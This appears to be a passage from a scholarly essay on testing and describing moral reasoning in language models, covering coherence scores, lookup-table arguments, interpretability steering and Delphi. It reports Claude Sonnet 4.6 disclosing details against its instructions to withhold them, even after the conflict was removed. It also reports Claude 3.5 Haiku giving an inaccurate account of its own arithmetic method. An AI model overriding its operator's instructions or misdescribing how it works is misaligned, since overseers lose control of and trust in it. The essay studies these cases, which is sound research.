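The same three researchers proposed a second approach that month, which ignores what a model says and looks only at what it does. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, set out four conditions that they think any coherent way of deciding must meet, whatever moral view lies behind it:

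- **Stability.** The model should act the same way when only the wording changes.
- **Monotonicity.** As one morally relevant quantity increases, such as the harm from a chemical leak, the model's rate of choosing an action may rise, fall or stay level, but should not go back and forth.
- **Decisiveness.** The model should not choose both ways about equally often in the same situation.
- **Pareto viability.** When everyone affected prefers one permitted option and those in authority agree, the model should choose it.

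In one of their three scenarios, an agent for a smart-home company must decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of the scenario, raised the price in five steps from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension, and ran each combination 100 times. In other versions they removed the conflict, for instance by having the person who manages the customer's affairs request the upgrade.

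They calculate a score for each condition. Suppose that a model recommends the upgrade in 90%, 60%, 70%, 40% and 10% of runs as the price rises. The rate moves 100 percentage points in total (30 + 10 + 30 + 30) but falls only 80 from start to finish, so monotonicity is 80/100 = 0.8 before a correction for chance. Decisiveness is 1 minus four times the average of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the rate at each price. It is 1 if the model always does the same thing at a given price, and 0 if it recommends the upgrade half the time at every price. A model's overall score for a scenario is the geometric mean of its four scores, so a zero on any condition makes the overall score zero.

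None of the nine models met all the conditions in all three scenarios. Average scores ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6. At one level of one scenario, paraphrasing alone changed the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose an action by 99 percentage points. Monotonicity was generally high, meaning that as the stakes rose, the models' choices usually either shifted steadily in one direction or stayed the same. Several models did well in one scenario and badly in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 0.99 in the chemical leak and 0.21 in a scenario about disclosing a financial company's data policies.

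The method avoids the problem of pluralism because it needs no answer key, so two models can reach opposite decisions and both score well. In the data-policy scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed the details almost every time, while Kimi K2.6 usually followed its instructions to withhold them, and they had the two highest scores. But Claude often insisted on disclosing the details even after learning that the company's documents contained errors and that the customer would rather read the policy online. It chose correctly in only about 72% of the cases without a conflict, but its overall score was 0.81 because it was so consistent elsewhere.

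The conditions are also not neutral between moral views. A model that flipped a coin between two kidney patients, on the principle that equal claims deserve equal chances, would score zero for decisiveness. And a model could meet every condition without caring about anyone, for instance by always maximising the company's profit unless everyone affected and everyone in charge preferred something else. Coherence may be necessary for moral competence, but it does not show that the decisions rest on moral considerations.

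Libert and colleagues go further and suggest that current LLM agents may not be the kind of thing that can be aligned with human values. Three scenarios, each built around a single scripted decision, are limited evidence for such a large conclusion. The experiment also had no human baseline, so it cannot show whether people would do better. Paraphrases probably would not move most people by 99 points, but the experiment did not test this.

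Both September studies tested the same nine models, so their results can be compared. GPT-5.4 was the best at defending its verdicts but had the lowest coherence score. Across all nine models, the rank correlation between average defence quality and average coherence is close to zero. Nine models are too few to rule out a modest relationship, and the two studies used different tasks. Still, an LLM that answers every objection to its verdict may not reach the same verdict if someone rewords the question.

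## Looking at the internal process, and whether behaviour alone could show understanding

Even if an LLM gave consistent answers, adapted them to new cases and defended them well, a sceptic could still ask whether reasoning produced them. Some philosophers think behaviour alone could never answer that question, because a process that nobody would call reasoning could produce the same behaviour.

### A machine that looks up every answer

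The best-known argument for this view comes from the philosopher Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He starts with an hour-long Turing test. People can type only so much in that time, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. Block imagines programmers giving a machine a list of every conversation in which one party's replies are sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints the next line. When the judge answers, it finds those that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

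This machine can respond sensibly to anything the judge might say. Yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He compares it to a man called Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once, playing White against one and Black against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so all his brilliant moves come from them.

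Suppose a panel of thoughtful people writes a verdict and a justification for every moral dilemma that fits on a page, along with a reply to every objection. A machine that stores all this has an entry for each version of the dictator game. It would split a windfall equally, hand over the money if it was the stranger's wages, and give the same answer if the question included an irrelevant story about a foul smell. It would pass any test that consists only of changing the question and checking the answer. Its verdict would even change in the right direction when a morally relevant fact changed, although only the panel had weighed the facts.

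Block allows that an intelligent system may work differently from people. He imagines Martians who write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose minds work quite differently from ours. Calling them unintelligent for that reason, he argues, would be chauvinism. His argument rules out only certain kinds of process, such as looking up stored replies. Similarly, a system could respond to moral considerations through a process unlike the human one, so evidence against the fifth claim need not count against the fourth.

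### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) draws a broader conclusion from a similar story. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass him notes in Chinese, and he follows the rules to work out which characters to send back. His answers look like a native speaker's to the people outside, but he doesn't understand what they mean. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, because it too only manipulates symbols according to rules.

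Critics often reply that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

Finding that a model doesn't work by lookup would remove Block's objection but not Searle's. If Searle is right, researchers who look inside a model will find only more symbol manipulation, and nothing they discover could show that the model understands why stealing is wrong. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, calls Searle's view "an article of faith that is too woolly to argue against". That is harsh, since Searle does support his view with the example of the man in the room. But the example will persuade only those who already think that a system cannot understand something unless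 the person carrying out its rules does.

### A table larger than the universe

Block's machine could not exist in practice. Block mentions a rough estimate that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences. If an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the particles in the universe.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, worked out how long a conversation the largest possible table could cover. People speak about 200 words a minute, and he assumes that each word carries about 5 bits of information, which comes to 16.7 bits a second. The number of possible conversations lasting *t* seconds is then 2^(16.7*t*). If the machine stores just one bit for each, the longest conversation it can handle is

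*t* = log₂(storage in bits) ÷ 16.7

Shieber lets the machine use the whole universe as its memory, with one bit in every cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across. That gives it roughly 5 × 10¹⁸³ bits, enough for 37 seconds of conversation. If the universe were ten times older, and so larger, the machine would gain only 0.6 seconds. The machine also has to fetch each reply from storage, and because no signal travels faster than light, this reduces the limit to about 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile and a more realistic storage density would manage less than six seconds.

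The same formula applies to an LLM. Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At 16 bits each, they hold 1.28 × 10¹¹ bits, enough for a lookup table covering 2.2 seconds of conversation, or about seven words. Most moral dilemmas are much longer, so the model cannot be looking up its verdicts in a table of all possible dilemmas.

Block replies that his machine only needs to be logically possible. That is enough for his aim of refuting a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly. But the machine could never exist, which matters a great deal when someone is judging a real LLM rather than a definition.

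However, Block also describes a smaller machine that would combine a modest store of conversations with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot, which looked for words such as "father" and gave stock replies. An LLM that had memorised the famous dilemmas and handled others by matching surface patterns would be a sophisticated version of this hybrid. It would fit in an ordinary computer's memory, so Shieber's calculation does not rule it out.

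### What success on new cases can prove

Success on new cases is better evidence against the hybrid, because a store of familiar examples helps less with them. Shieber makes this argument precise using the idea of an interactive proof from computer science. One party claims to have an ability, and the other asks randomly chosen questions until the first is extremely unlikely to have succeeded by luck.

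Suppose that a system can respond sensibly to fewer than half of all possible questions. The probability that it still gets more than three-quarters of *k* randomly chosen questions right is less than

e^(−*k*/16)

That chance is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. A system that passes such a test almost certainly has a general ability. No table could hold all the answers, so the system must have a more compact way of producing them.

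This guarantee depends on drawing the questions at random from everything the system might face. Researchers tend to write moral dilemmas like those they have read, and LLMs have trained on much of the same material. A general ability can also have a serious gap. If a model judges well except in one kind of case that makes up 1% of the total, 100 random dilemmas have a 37% chance of including no cases of that kind (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Adversarial cases, such as the father who donates sperm to his son, reveal gaps faster, but passing them does not provide Shieber's statistical guarantee.

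Shieber claims to have answered Block's argument, but he does not claim to have shown that passing the Turing test is enough for intelligence. Similarly, even a perfect score on a moral test would establish only that a system gives appropriate answers across a wide range of dilemmas. The system would be unlikely to have memorised its verdicts, but the score would not show whether it weighs the considerations as its answers suggest.

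### Other people, and machines trained on their words

Nobody can observe another person's reasoning. We infer from what a friend says and does that she weighed her options. If behaviour is enough evidence of reasoning in people, it may seem unfair to demand more from a machine.

But we know more about our friends than how they behave. We know that they have brains and upbringings like ours, and that we have often thought about a hard choice before we explain it. We also have few other explanations for what they say. If a small child protests that her brother should not be punished because he did not know the rule, she is unlikely to be reproducing something she has read.

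An LLM has been trained on many protests of this kind, so it would probably produce fluent moral explanations whether or not it had reached its verdict by reasoning.

Some invented numbers show how much this weakens the inference. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that reasoning and imitation are equally likely, and that a system that reasons would give a good explanation 90% of the time. If an imitator would do so only 10% of the time, hearing a good explanation raises the probability of reasoning to 90%. If an imitator would do so 80% of the time, the probability rises only to 53%:

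0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53

Behaviour can still be strong evidence of moral reasoning if imitation would not predict it. A model's correct response to a change in a moral problem is much stronger evidence than a good essay on the trolley problem if no existing text discusses that change. Training on human text does not count against reasoning. People's moral writing depends on harm, promises and need, so keeping track of these may be an efficient way for a model to predict it. However, imitation and reasoning predict much of the same behaviour.

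### What people owe to machines

In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, John Danaher defends ethical behaviourism, his name for the view that behaviour is evidence of moral status. A robot has moral status if there are moral limits on how people may treat it. Danaher argues that if a robot behaves roughly like a being that has moral status, we should give it the same status. For example, if we owe duties to animals because they feel pain, then we owe similar duties to a robot that consistently behaves as though it is in pain.

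Danaher claims that we can only find out about inner states through behaviour, so behaviour has to be sufficient evidence of them. If a friend limps into your office complaining of a sore leg, and the next day you see him sprinting down the street, you would conclude that he had been pretending, but only because you had seen more of his behaviour. Danaher does not deny that inner states exist, or that they may be what ultimately gives a being moral status.

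Michael Hauskeller argues that a robot's behaviour is no reason to think it expresses anything as long as the robot's programming can explain that behaviour. Danaher replies that parents and scientists could design a baby through genetic engineering, and we would not deny that baby moral status. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a designed being cannot have moral status, but it is less convincing about evidence. Genetic engineers would not be training the baby to reproduce recordings of other babies crying, whereas developers train LLMs to reproduce what people write. *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* (2020), a critique of the theory, argues that its strongest version relies on inference to the best explanation. For an LLM's behaviour, training on human text is one of the explanations to compare.

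Even if Danaher is right about moral status, his view does not show that a machine reasons morally. A newborn baby has moral status but cannot reason about what it ought to do. Mistakes about moral status and moral reasoning also have different consequences. Someone who is unsure whether a robot feels pain may decide to treat it kindly because doing otherwise could be cruel, although unnecessary kindness has drawbacks too. A hospital that is unsure whether an LLM reasons morally has reason to be cautious about letting it allocate kidneys. Evidence strong enough to justify treating a robot kindly may be too weak to justify trusting an LLM with that decision.

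Danaher's view is compatible with looking inside an AI system. He counts brain activity as behaviour because scientists can record it. By the same standard, a recording of a model's internal activity would also be behavioural evidence, though most people use the word "behaviour" more narrowly.

### Acting without a mind, and understanding why

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue for a "mindless morality", in which a system can be a moral agent without feelings, intentions or free will. It must be able to cause moral good or harm, interact with its surroundings, change its state without direct outside prompting and adapt its rules to experience. Whether it meets these conditions depends on the level of detail at which one describes it.

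Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility. If a scheduling program harms patients, a hospital can treat it as the source of the harm and correct it or switch it off, without blaming it as it would a person. This distinction is useful for discussing software that acts on its own. But their definition of a moral agent leaves out mental states, so calling a program a moral agent in this sense does not show whether it reasoned or understood what it was doing.

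Others think grasping why an act is right matters a great deal. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills describes a woman called Eleanor, who learns from a reliable friend that eating meat is wrong and simply believes her. Eleanor may know that it is wrong, but she doesn't understand why. According to Hills, someone who understands can follow an explanation, give one in their own words, and draw the right conclusion from the reasons, including in similar cases. If Eleanor then wonders whether eating eggs is wrong, her friend's verdict on meat will not help her much. Hills also connects understanding with doing the right thing for the right reasons, which Kant's self-interested shopkeeper fails to do.

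Researchers can test for most of the abilities on Hills's list, for example by changing the facts of a dilemma and seeing whether an LLM draws the right new conclusion. An LLM that reliably passed such tests would plausibly have at least part of the understanding she describes. But Block's machine could give the same answers by looking them up in its table, without grasping how the reasons support the verdict. So on an account like Hills's, it helps to know how a model gets from the facts to its answer.

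### Finding features for generosity

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal activity behind gifts in the dictator game. They used the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B, whose parameters Meta has published, so researchers can record and change its internal activity.

The model had to split $100 with another player. The researchers averaged the valid amounts among its ten most likely next pieces of text, weighted by probability, rather than collecting a single answer. If the model gave "50" a probability of 0.6 and "0" a probability of 0.2, and the rest were not amounts, the gift would be recorded as (0.6 × 50 + 0.2 × 0) ÷ 0.8 = $37.50.

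The model gave 46.4% under neutral instructions, 49.1% when told it was "a generous decision maker", and 22.1% with "selfish" in place of "generous". The generous persona raised giving by only 2.7 percentage points and the selfish one lowered it by 24.3, so most of the contrast the researchers went on to study comes from telling the model to be selfish.

As the model processes text, each of its 32 layers produces a long list of numbers. A single number rarely means much, because the model mixes many signals together. The researchers separated these signals with sparse autoencoders, which are neural networks that learn to rewrite such a list as a sum of simpler patterns called features:

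*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Here *h* is the model's list of numbers, each *d* is the fixed pattern of one feature, and each *f* is how active that feature is. "Sparse" means only a few features are active at once. A feature often corresponds to something recognisable, and one way to guess what it represents is to check which words it makes the model more likely to produce.

To find the features related to generosity, the researchers subtracted the model's activity under the selfish prompt from its activity under the generous one. They then scored each feature by how well its pattern lined up with this difference:

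score = *δ* · *d*

If the difference *δ* were (2, −1) and a feature's pattern *d* were (0.6, 0.8), the score would be 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. The positive sign means the generous prompt shifts the model's activity in that feature's direction.

The researchers repeated this with eight variations on the pair of prompts, changing the amount of money or using words such as "prosocial" and "egoistic". They kept only features that ranked highly and had the same sign in every pair, then took the top 2,048, about 0.024% of all features. Most of these were in the middle layers.

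### Swapping and amplifying the features

A feature might accompany generous answers without helping to produce them. To check this, Zhang and colleagues ran the model with the generous prompt but replaced the activity of selected features with the values they had under the selfish prompt. This made the gift smaller, and doing the reverse made it larger.

They also compared groups of features. The features they called "System 1" were relatively more active on questions that call for a quick judgement, such as whether a film review is positive. Those they called "System 2" were relatively more active on problems with several steps, such as school arithmetic. Swapping the 328 System 2 features lowered the generous persona's gift by 10.3 percentage points, or 38% of the gap between the two personas. Swapping the 327 System 1 features lowered it by 1.0 point, and swapping an equally large random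 set of unclassified features lowered it by 0.6 points.

The researchers then combined the differences for both groups into what they call a steering vector, **f**, and added it to the model's activity while the model read a prompt with no persona:

*h*′ = *h* + *α***f**

A positive *α* pushes the model in the generous direction and a negative *α* in the selfish direction. In the dictator game, positive values moved the gift towards an equal split and negative values moved it towards zero.

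The same vector, built only from the dictator game, also changed the model's behaviour in other games. In the trust game, the model normally sent 16.4% of its money to the other player. It sent 43.2% when *α* was 1 and 2.8% when *α* was −1. Contributions in the public goods game and offers in the ultimatum game also rose when *α* was 1 and fell when it was −1.

These results show more than a comparison of average gifts would. Changing the features changes the gift, so the features causally affect it. The transfer between games is also hard to explain if the model stores a separate answer for each one. This is some evidence that a tendency to share can carry over to new situations, at least within this family of games.

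### Generosity, or a preference for half

It is less clear what the features represent. Sending more money in the trust game may not be generous, since a self-interested investor who expects a good return would also send more. The ultimatum game is more revealing, because steering in the "generous" direction also raised the lowest offer the model would accept, whereas a responder who cared about the proposer's income would accept low offers. The change could reflect a concern for fairness or a tendency to name a number closer to half the total.

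That second explanation remains possible because the researchers labelled features using lists of keywords. A feature that promotes the words "zero" and "0" counts as self-interested, and one that promotes "split" and "50" counts as fairness. Answering "0" in a dictator game is selfish, but a feature that promotes the digit doesn't necessarily represent selfishness.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether steering just changes numerical answers by applying it to three puzzles. In one, a bat and a ball cost $12 together, the bat costs $10 more than the ball, and the model must work out the ball's price. Steering hardly affected the answers, which rules out a vector that pushes every number up or down. But each puzzle has one correct answer, while the size of a gift is a free choice. The researchers also tried steering in a closer comparison, a task like deciding how much of $100 to put into a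 risky investment, which affects nobody else. If steering changes investments as much as gifts, it is affecting something broader than concern for other people.

Their modified dictator game could help too. In one version the other player received only a quarter of what the model gave, and in another they received four times as much. If *m* is this multiplier, a player who wants both sides to finish with the same amount should give

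*x* = 100 ÷ (1 + *m*)

A player who wants both players to end up with the same amount would give $80 when the multiplier is 0.25, leaving each with $20, and $20 when it is 4, leaving each with $80. A player who prefers to give half would give $50 in both versions. Positive steering also raised gifts in the modified games, but either generosity or a preference for giving half could explain an increase. To tell them apart, researchers would need to compare the amounts given with these predictions.

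### Playing a character

The features also came from comparing two persona words, so they may represent how the model plays a generous or selfish character and have little to do with how it decides without a persona. The steering experiments used prompts with no persona, but this only partly addresses the concern, because they show that adding a pattern to the model's activity can change its gift, not that its usual gift of 46.4% depends on that pattern. Researchers could test this by switching the features off under a neutral prompt.

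An experiment on moral reasoning could vary the facts of the case instead of the model's persona. Researchers could compare the model's activity when the $100 is a windfall with its activity when the money is the stranger's wages, and find the features that differ. They could then copy those features from the wages prompt into the model's run on the windfall prompt. If the model gave the money back as though it belonged to the stranger, that would be direct evidence for the fourth claim, because the features would carry information about a morally relevant consideration and affect the choice. An experiment with personas would not provide this evidence, because being told to act generously is not a moral reason to give anyone money.

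Zhang and colleagues say that their "System 1" and "System 2" labels only describe which benchmark questions activate the features and do not imply human-like cognition, though the labels may remind readers of Greene's theory that automatic and controlled processes both shape human moral judgement. They do suggest that the results fit theories in which people need self-control to be altruistic, because most of the fairness features fell into the System 2 group. But arithmetic problems often involve halves and equal shares, so a feature that promotes the word "half" might well be active on them whether or not it has anything to do with self-control. One of their sample questions, for example, is about a robe that needs some blue fibre and "half that much white fiber".

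The researchers also found many more features linked to negative words than to positive ones. They suggest that the model's choices may have more to do with avoiding feelings such as guilt than with seeking moral satisfaction. But their experiment gives little support to this, since swapping the features linked to sentiment hardly changed the gifts.

### Larger models

Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and larger ones may reach their decisions differently. Researchers have already used sparse autoencoders on larger models, including Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, from which Templeton and colleagues (2024) extracted features. Zhang and colleagues also cite Ma's *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation* (2026) as recent work on changing prosocial choices by manipulating a model's internal representations. Such experiments require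 access to a model's internals, so outside researchers cannot run them on most leading commercial systems unless the developers cooperate.

Internal evidence can also show whether a model's explanation of its own answer is accurate. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the approximate size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the last digits and carrying the one.

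Researchers could make the same comparison for a moral verdict. Suppose a model says it gave a kidney to the younger patient because of her age, her health and her three children. They could suppress the features for each of these facts in turn. If the verdict changed only when they suppressed the features for age, they would have reason to doubt the model's explanation, even if it sounded sensible.

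## Wording the claim so that it matches the evidence

Oliveira and colleagues call their Overcooked study a proof of concept, which is a demonstration that a method can work in one restricted setting. One success justifies that description, but it doesn't show that the method would work in less restricted settings.

The study shows that an algorithm can estimate different rewards from two groups' play, and that those rewards lead agents to behave differently. It leaves open whether the method would work with larger systems, more groups, or values other than sharing, such as honesty. It also leaves open whether people would share less when helping costs them money, and whether the learned weights match what members of either group value.

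Rajesh Rao, the senior researcher, said in the University of Washington press release that the team thinks its demonstrations "would scale" with more data and greater variety. Variety would probably help more than quantity, since more recordings from the same kitchen would leave the reward just as ambiguous. Rao also suggested that a company could train its model on a culture's values before releasing it there. But the study's reward function is a network with only about 4,000 parameters, and the researchers chose its 18 inputs. Commercial LLMs have billions of parameters and take in free text, so Rao's suggestion is a reasonable hypothesis for another study to test.

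### One study, many descriptions

Oliveira and colleagues used "Moral Machines" and "Human Value Systems" in the title of their 2023 preprint, but changed these to "AI" and "altruistic cultural values" for the 2025 article. They also revised the abstract, replacing the claim that the learned reward functions "govern the agents' moral values" with the claim that they "govern the agents' actions". The abstract's later wording is better supported because the researchers could see what an agent did but had no separate measure of its moral values.

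The 2023 abstract also described agents that could "continually learn" by observing and interacting with people, but the agents learned from recordings of a single round and never interacted with anyone. The 2025 abstract drops "continually" and claims only that agents can learn "directly from observing human behavior".

One of the changes made the claim stronger. In 2023 the researchers wrote that AI agents "could potentially be endowed" with the ability to learn values, and in 2025 that they "can be endowed" with it. By then the researchers had added the donation game, but no people had played it. The 2025 article describes the altruistic behaviour as "limited", but the preprint had already called it "very limited" near the end, where someone who read only the title and abstract would have missed it.

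The wording of the publicity varied more. In a University of Washington article from September 2025, Andrew Meltzoff stressed that the work was only an initial proof of concept, and he spoke of "altruistic-like values and behaviors". The data came from people playing a game, and the researchers had deliberately avoided asking for explicit judgements, but the article's writer described these people as "making explicit value judgments".

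The university wrote in its December press release that the agent trained on Latino play "gave away more onions" than the other agent. The article's main result is a higher Sharing Ratio, which is not a count of onions.

I-LABS, Meltzoff's institute at the university, wrote in *AI can pick up cultural values by mimicking how kids learn* that learning values by observation is "the same way that children learn". This is a claim about process, the strongest of the five. The researchers took inspiration from children's learning, but they did not compare it with how their algorithm repeatedly adjusts a reward.

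San Diego State University's *A new way to teach AI cultural values* (2026) includes a disclaimer that the study does not claim AI can "fully replicate human moral reasoning". The disclaimer is true, but "fully" suggests that the agents replicated some of it, and the experiment did not test moral reasoning. The university also described the donation game as "charitable giving", although a program only moved units between two simulated balances and no money went to charity.

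TUN's news article *AI Learns Cultural Values by Watching People Play Video Games* presented the donation result as a sign that the system had "internalized a broader preference for helping others". But the researchers, not the agent, carried the preference over from onions to money. TUN mentioned the small number of groups and the simplified game only near the end.

Research on health news suggests that the wording of a press release affects how journalists report a study. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner et al., 2014) compared 462 press releases from British universities with the original papers and the resulting news stories. About a third of the releases exaggerated causal claims. When a release did so, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. The study was observational, so some journalists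 might have exaggerated anyway. Even so, a university that wants accurate coverage should start by making its own press release accurate.

### What each limitation blocks

Oliveira and colleagues list seven limitations in the 2025 article. The table shows which of the five claims each limitation prevents the article from supporting, and what kind of study could remove that limitation.

| Limitation | Claims it blocks | A study that would help |
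|---|---|---|
| The researchers measured behaviour, not beliefs or intentions | The reward gives weight to others (2); moral considerations drive the choices (4); the process is human-like (5) | Ask players why they shared, and vary whether sharing helps the partner |
| Two groups and one behaviour | The weight carries over (3), if this means to other groups or values | Record many groups sharing, keeping promises and telling the truth |
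| Features built by hand for one game | The weight carries over without human help (3); moral considerations drive the choices (4) | Have agents learn features from many tasks, then test them on a new one |
| A simple online game | The weight carries over to everyday life (3) | Learn from one everyday task and predict the same people's behaviour in another |
| One clear altruistic option | Moral considerations drive the choices (4) | Make reasons conflict, such as a promise to one partner and another's greater need |
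| Low stakes | The estimated weight reflects people's concern for others (2) and carries over to costly help (3) | Pay players for each soup, at several different rates |
| No human data for the donation game | The agents match people there (1); the weight carries over as it does in people (3) | Have both groups play the donation game |

Asking players for their reasons would not be enough, because people often explain their choices inaccurately. Researchers would also have to compare the answers with how the same players behave when sharing no longer helps.

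Making participants pay for each soup could change the difference between the groups as well as the amount they share. The researchers acknowledge that the difference between Latino and White participants may have been exaggerated because sharing cost no money. If the difference disappeared when sharing did cost money, the study would have found a difference in how the groups play a game for points, which is a much narrower finding than a difference in altruism.

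The donation game needs a demanding test. If researchers only checked which of two groups donated more, a coin flip would be right half the time. With five groups, a random guess would have a 1 in 120 chance of putting them all in the right order. The researchers should also predict how much each group will donate, since an agent could get the order right and still be far too generous.

The list leaves out the problem of identifiability, which more groups and higher stakes would not solve.

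### Delphi, from "moral machine" to prediction

Unlike the Overcooked agents, which learned from what people did, the language model Delphi learned from what people said was right or wrong. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, trained it on 1.7 million judgements, mostly from educated White Americans. A user types in a short description and Delphi outputs a verdict. It labels killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong.

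The Allen Institute for AI released Delphi in October 2021. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, the institute first billed it as a "moral machine". Visitors quickly got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts. Within days the website carried a disclaimer, and users soon had to tick three boxes before asking a question.

The research paper's title became more cautious too. The first preprint was titled *Delphi: Towards Machine Ethics and Norms*. The team later changed this to a question, *Can Machines Learn Morality? The Delphi Experiment*, and the 2025 journal title refers only to an investigation. In the journal abstract, Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as "trained to predict the moral judgements of US participants". This description is good because it specifies what the system does and whose judgements it predicts. They also report pervasive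 biases and say they do not necessarily endorse the judgements in their dataset.

The evidence supports that description. Delphi's answers matched the human labels on 92.8% of examples it had not seen, while GPT-4 scored 79.5% without being shown any examples. But the same article has a section on Delphi's "emergent moral capabilities", which suggests more than successful prediction. Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only a thousandth of the examples, so it had probably learned much of what it needed in its earlier training. This weakens the claim that the moral examples taught it morality.

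Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* praises Delphi more than its matching score supports. Predicting people's verdicts does not make a system ethical, and many of the situations Delphi judges are not dilemmas. For example, Discover reports that Delphi calls ignoring a phone call from your boss bad, but justifiable during a meeting.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that even a very accurate version of Delphi could only mimic the judgements of the people who supplied its data, at the time they supplied it. They do not think an average of those judgements can replace ethics, because moral norms develop through debate and dissent. They also point out that some of Delphi's verdicts are not moral ones. For example, its verdict that drinking soy milk is "bad" for someone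 with a soy allergy is health advice.

Their other main objection is to the Delphi team's description of the system as a model of descriptive ethics, meaning that it describes what people think. A user who reads "It's wrong" receives a moral verdict, not a description of opinion. Talat and colleagues conclude that any system that produces moral judgements is prescriptive, whatever its developers intend.

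That is right about the answers Delphi gave, but a different answer could avoid the problem. "Most of our American annotators would probably call this wrong" is a prediction that a survey could check. Some users would still treat it as advice, but they would know whose opinion they were getting. Jiang and colleagues accept that a system trained only on people's judgements will inherit their prejudices. They propose combining these judgements with general principles that can correct them.

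### Words borrowed from human minds

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews the risks of describing AI systems in human terms. Even an ordinary verb can suggest a mind, as in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", which presents a program as a speaker. The paper recommends describing what researchers observed, for example by writing that ChatGPT's outputs received a score similar to people's instead of that ChatGPT performs at a human level.

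A mental term such as "reasoning" can be useful shorthand if the writer explains what it covers and does not use it to imply that the system has a human capacity that has not been demonstrated. Replacing it with "computation" would not always help, because readers also need to know what the computation does.

It is less clear how much such wording affects readers. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 718 people in the United States answer questions about AI before and after reading several pages on LLMs or recommendation systems. Some read a version with human-like language, such as "how they think", while others read about "the mechanisms behind them". Another 97 people read warnings about severe dangers from AI.

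The researchers used 13 measures, including who was responsible for harm and whether AI would replace human workers. When they combined the results for both technologies, the evidence favoured little or no effect of human-like wording on 12 measures and was inconclusive on the other. The warnings made people see AI's effect on society less positively and have less confidence in safety testing.

These results make it unlikely that a few human-like phrases will quickly transform someone's general opinion of AI. But the experiment did not measure whether participants believed that an AI system understands, reasons morally or has values, which is the misunderstanding that matters most here. Hou and colleagues note that effects could build up with repeated exposure. Freire and colleagues cite a study by Petersen and Almor in which describing AI as an agent or as an instrument did affect how people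 assigned responsibility for harm.

Whatever the effect on readers, a claim that an agent has "internalised altruism" needs evidence about what the agent learned.

### Sample wordings for the five claims

The examples below describe an imaginary LLM in the dictator game. Each wording needs at least the evidence beside it.

| Claim | Sample wording | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choices match people's on average | "The model gave £2.80 on average, as did 200 British students in the same game." | The same rules and hypothetical money for both, many runs, and the full range of gifts reported beside the average |
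| 2. Choices fit a reward that gives weight to others | "In this game, a rule that counts the stranger's money at 0.4 of the model's own predicts its gifts." | Gifts at several prices of giving, and better predictions on unused data than rules based on norms, habit or self-interest |
| 3. The weight carries over | "The weight estimated in the dictator game also predicted the model's choices in two unfamiliar tasks." | Predictions written down beforehand and tested on new tasks, with human data if the claim is that people's generosity carries over in the same way |
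| 4. Morally relevant considerations drive the choices | "In these new cases, the stranger's need and prior claim to the money changed the gift, while irrelevant details had little effect." | Controlled changes to one fact at a time, including cases where a familiar answer would be wrong |
| 5. The process is like the human one | "The model's choices depend on two competing processes like those in Greene's theory of human judgement." | Good evidence for that theory in people, and experiments on the model's internals that produce the predicted changes and count against other explanations |

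The first wording also gives the number and nationality of the people, because "humans" would suggest a much wider comparison. The fourth is limited to the cases tested. Calling the model a moral reasoner in general would require evidence from many kinds of moral problem.

A summary of the Overcooked study that matches its evidence would be: "Researchers estimated a reward function for each of two groups of Americans from how they played a cooking game. The function for the group that shared more gave more weight to sharing. When they transferred two of the values to a simulated money game, the agent with the larger weight on its partner donated more often. Nobody has yet tested whether the two groups of people would differ in the same way."

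### Whether careful wording undersells the result

Researchers may reply that constant qualification hides real achievements. Delphi predicted its annotators' judgements better than GPT-4 did, and the Overcooked rewards could be applied to six new kitchens without retraining, but a reader who sees a long list of caveats may conclude that neither team found anything. We also don't usually add "in this laboratory" when we say that people are generous, though List's experiments may be a reason to.

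A sentence that accurately states a result and its setting doesn't need vague hedges as well. "AI could potentially learn human values" sounds cautious but leaves out which values, whose values and what the system did. "The agent with the larger weight donated more often in a simulated game" is a narrower claim with better support, even though it contains no "could" or "potentially".

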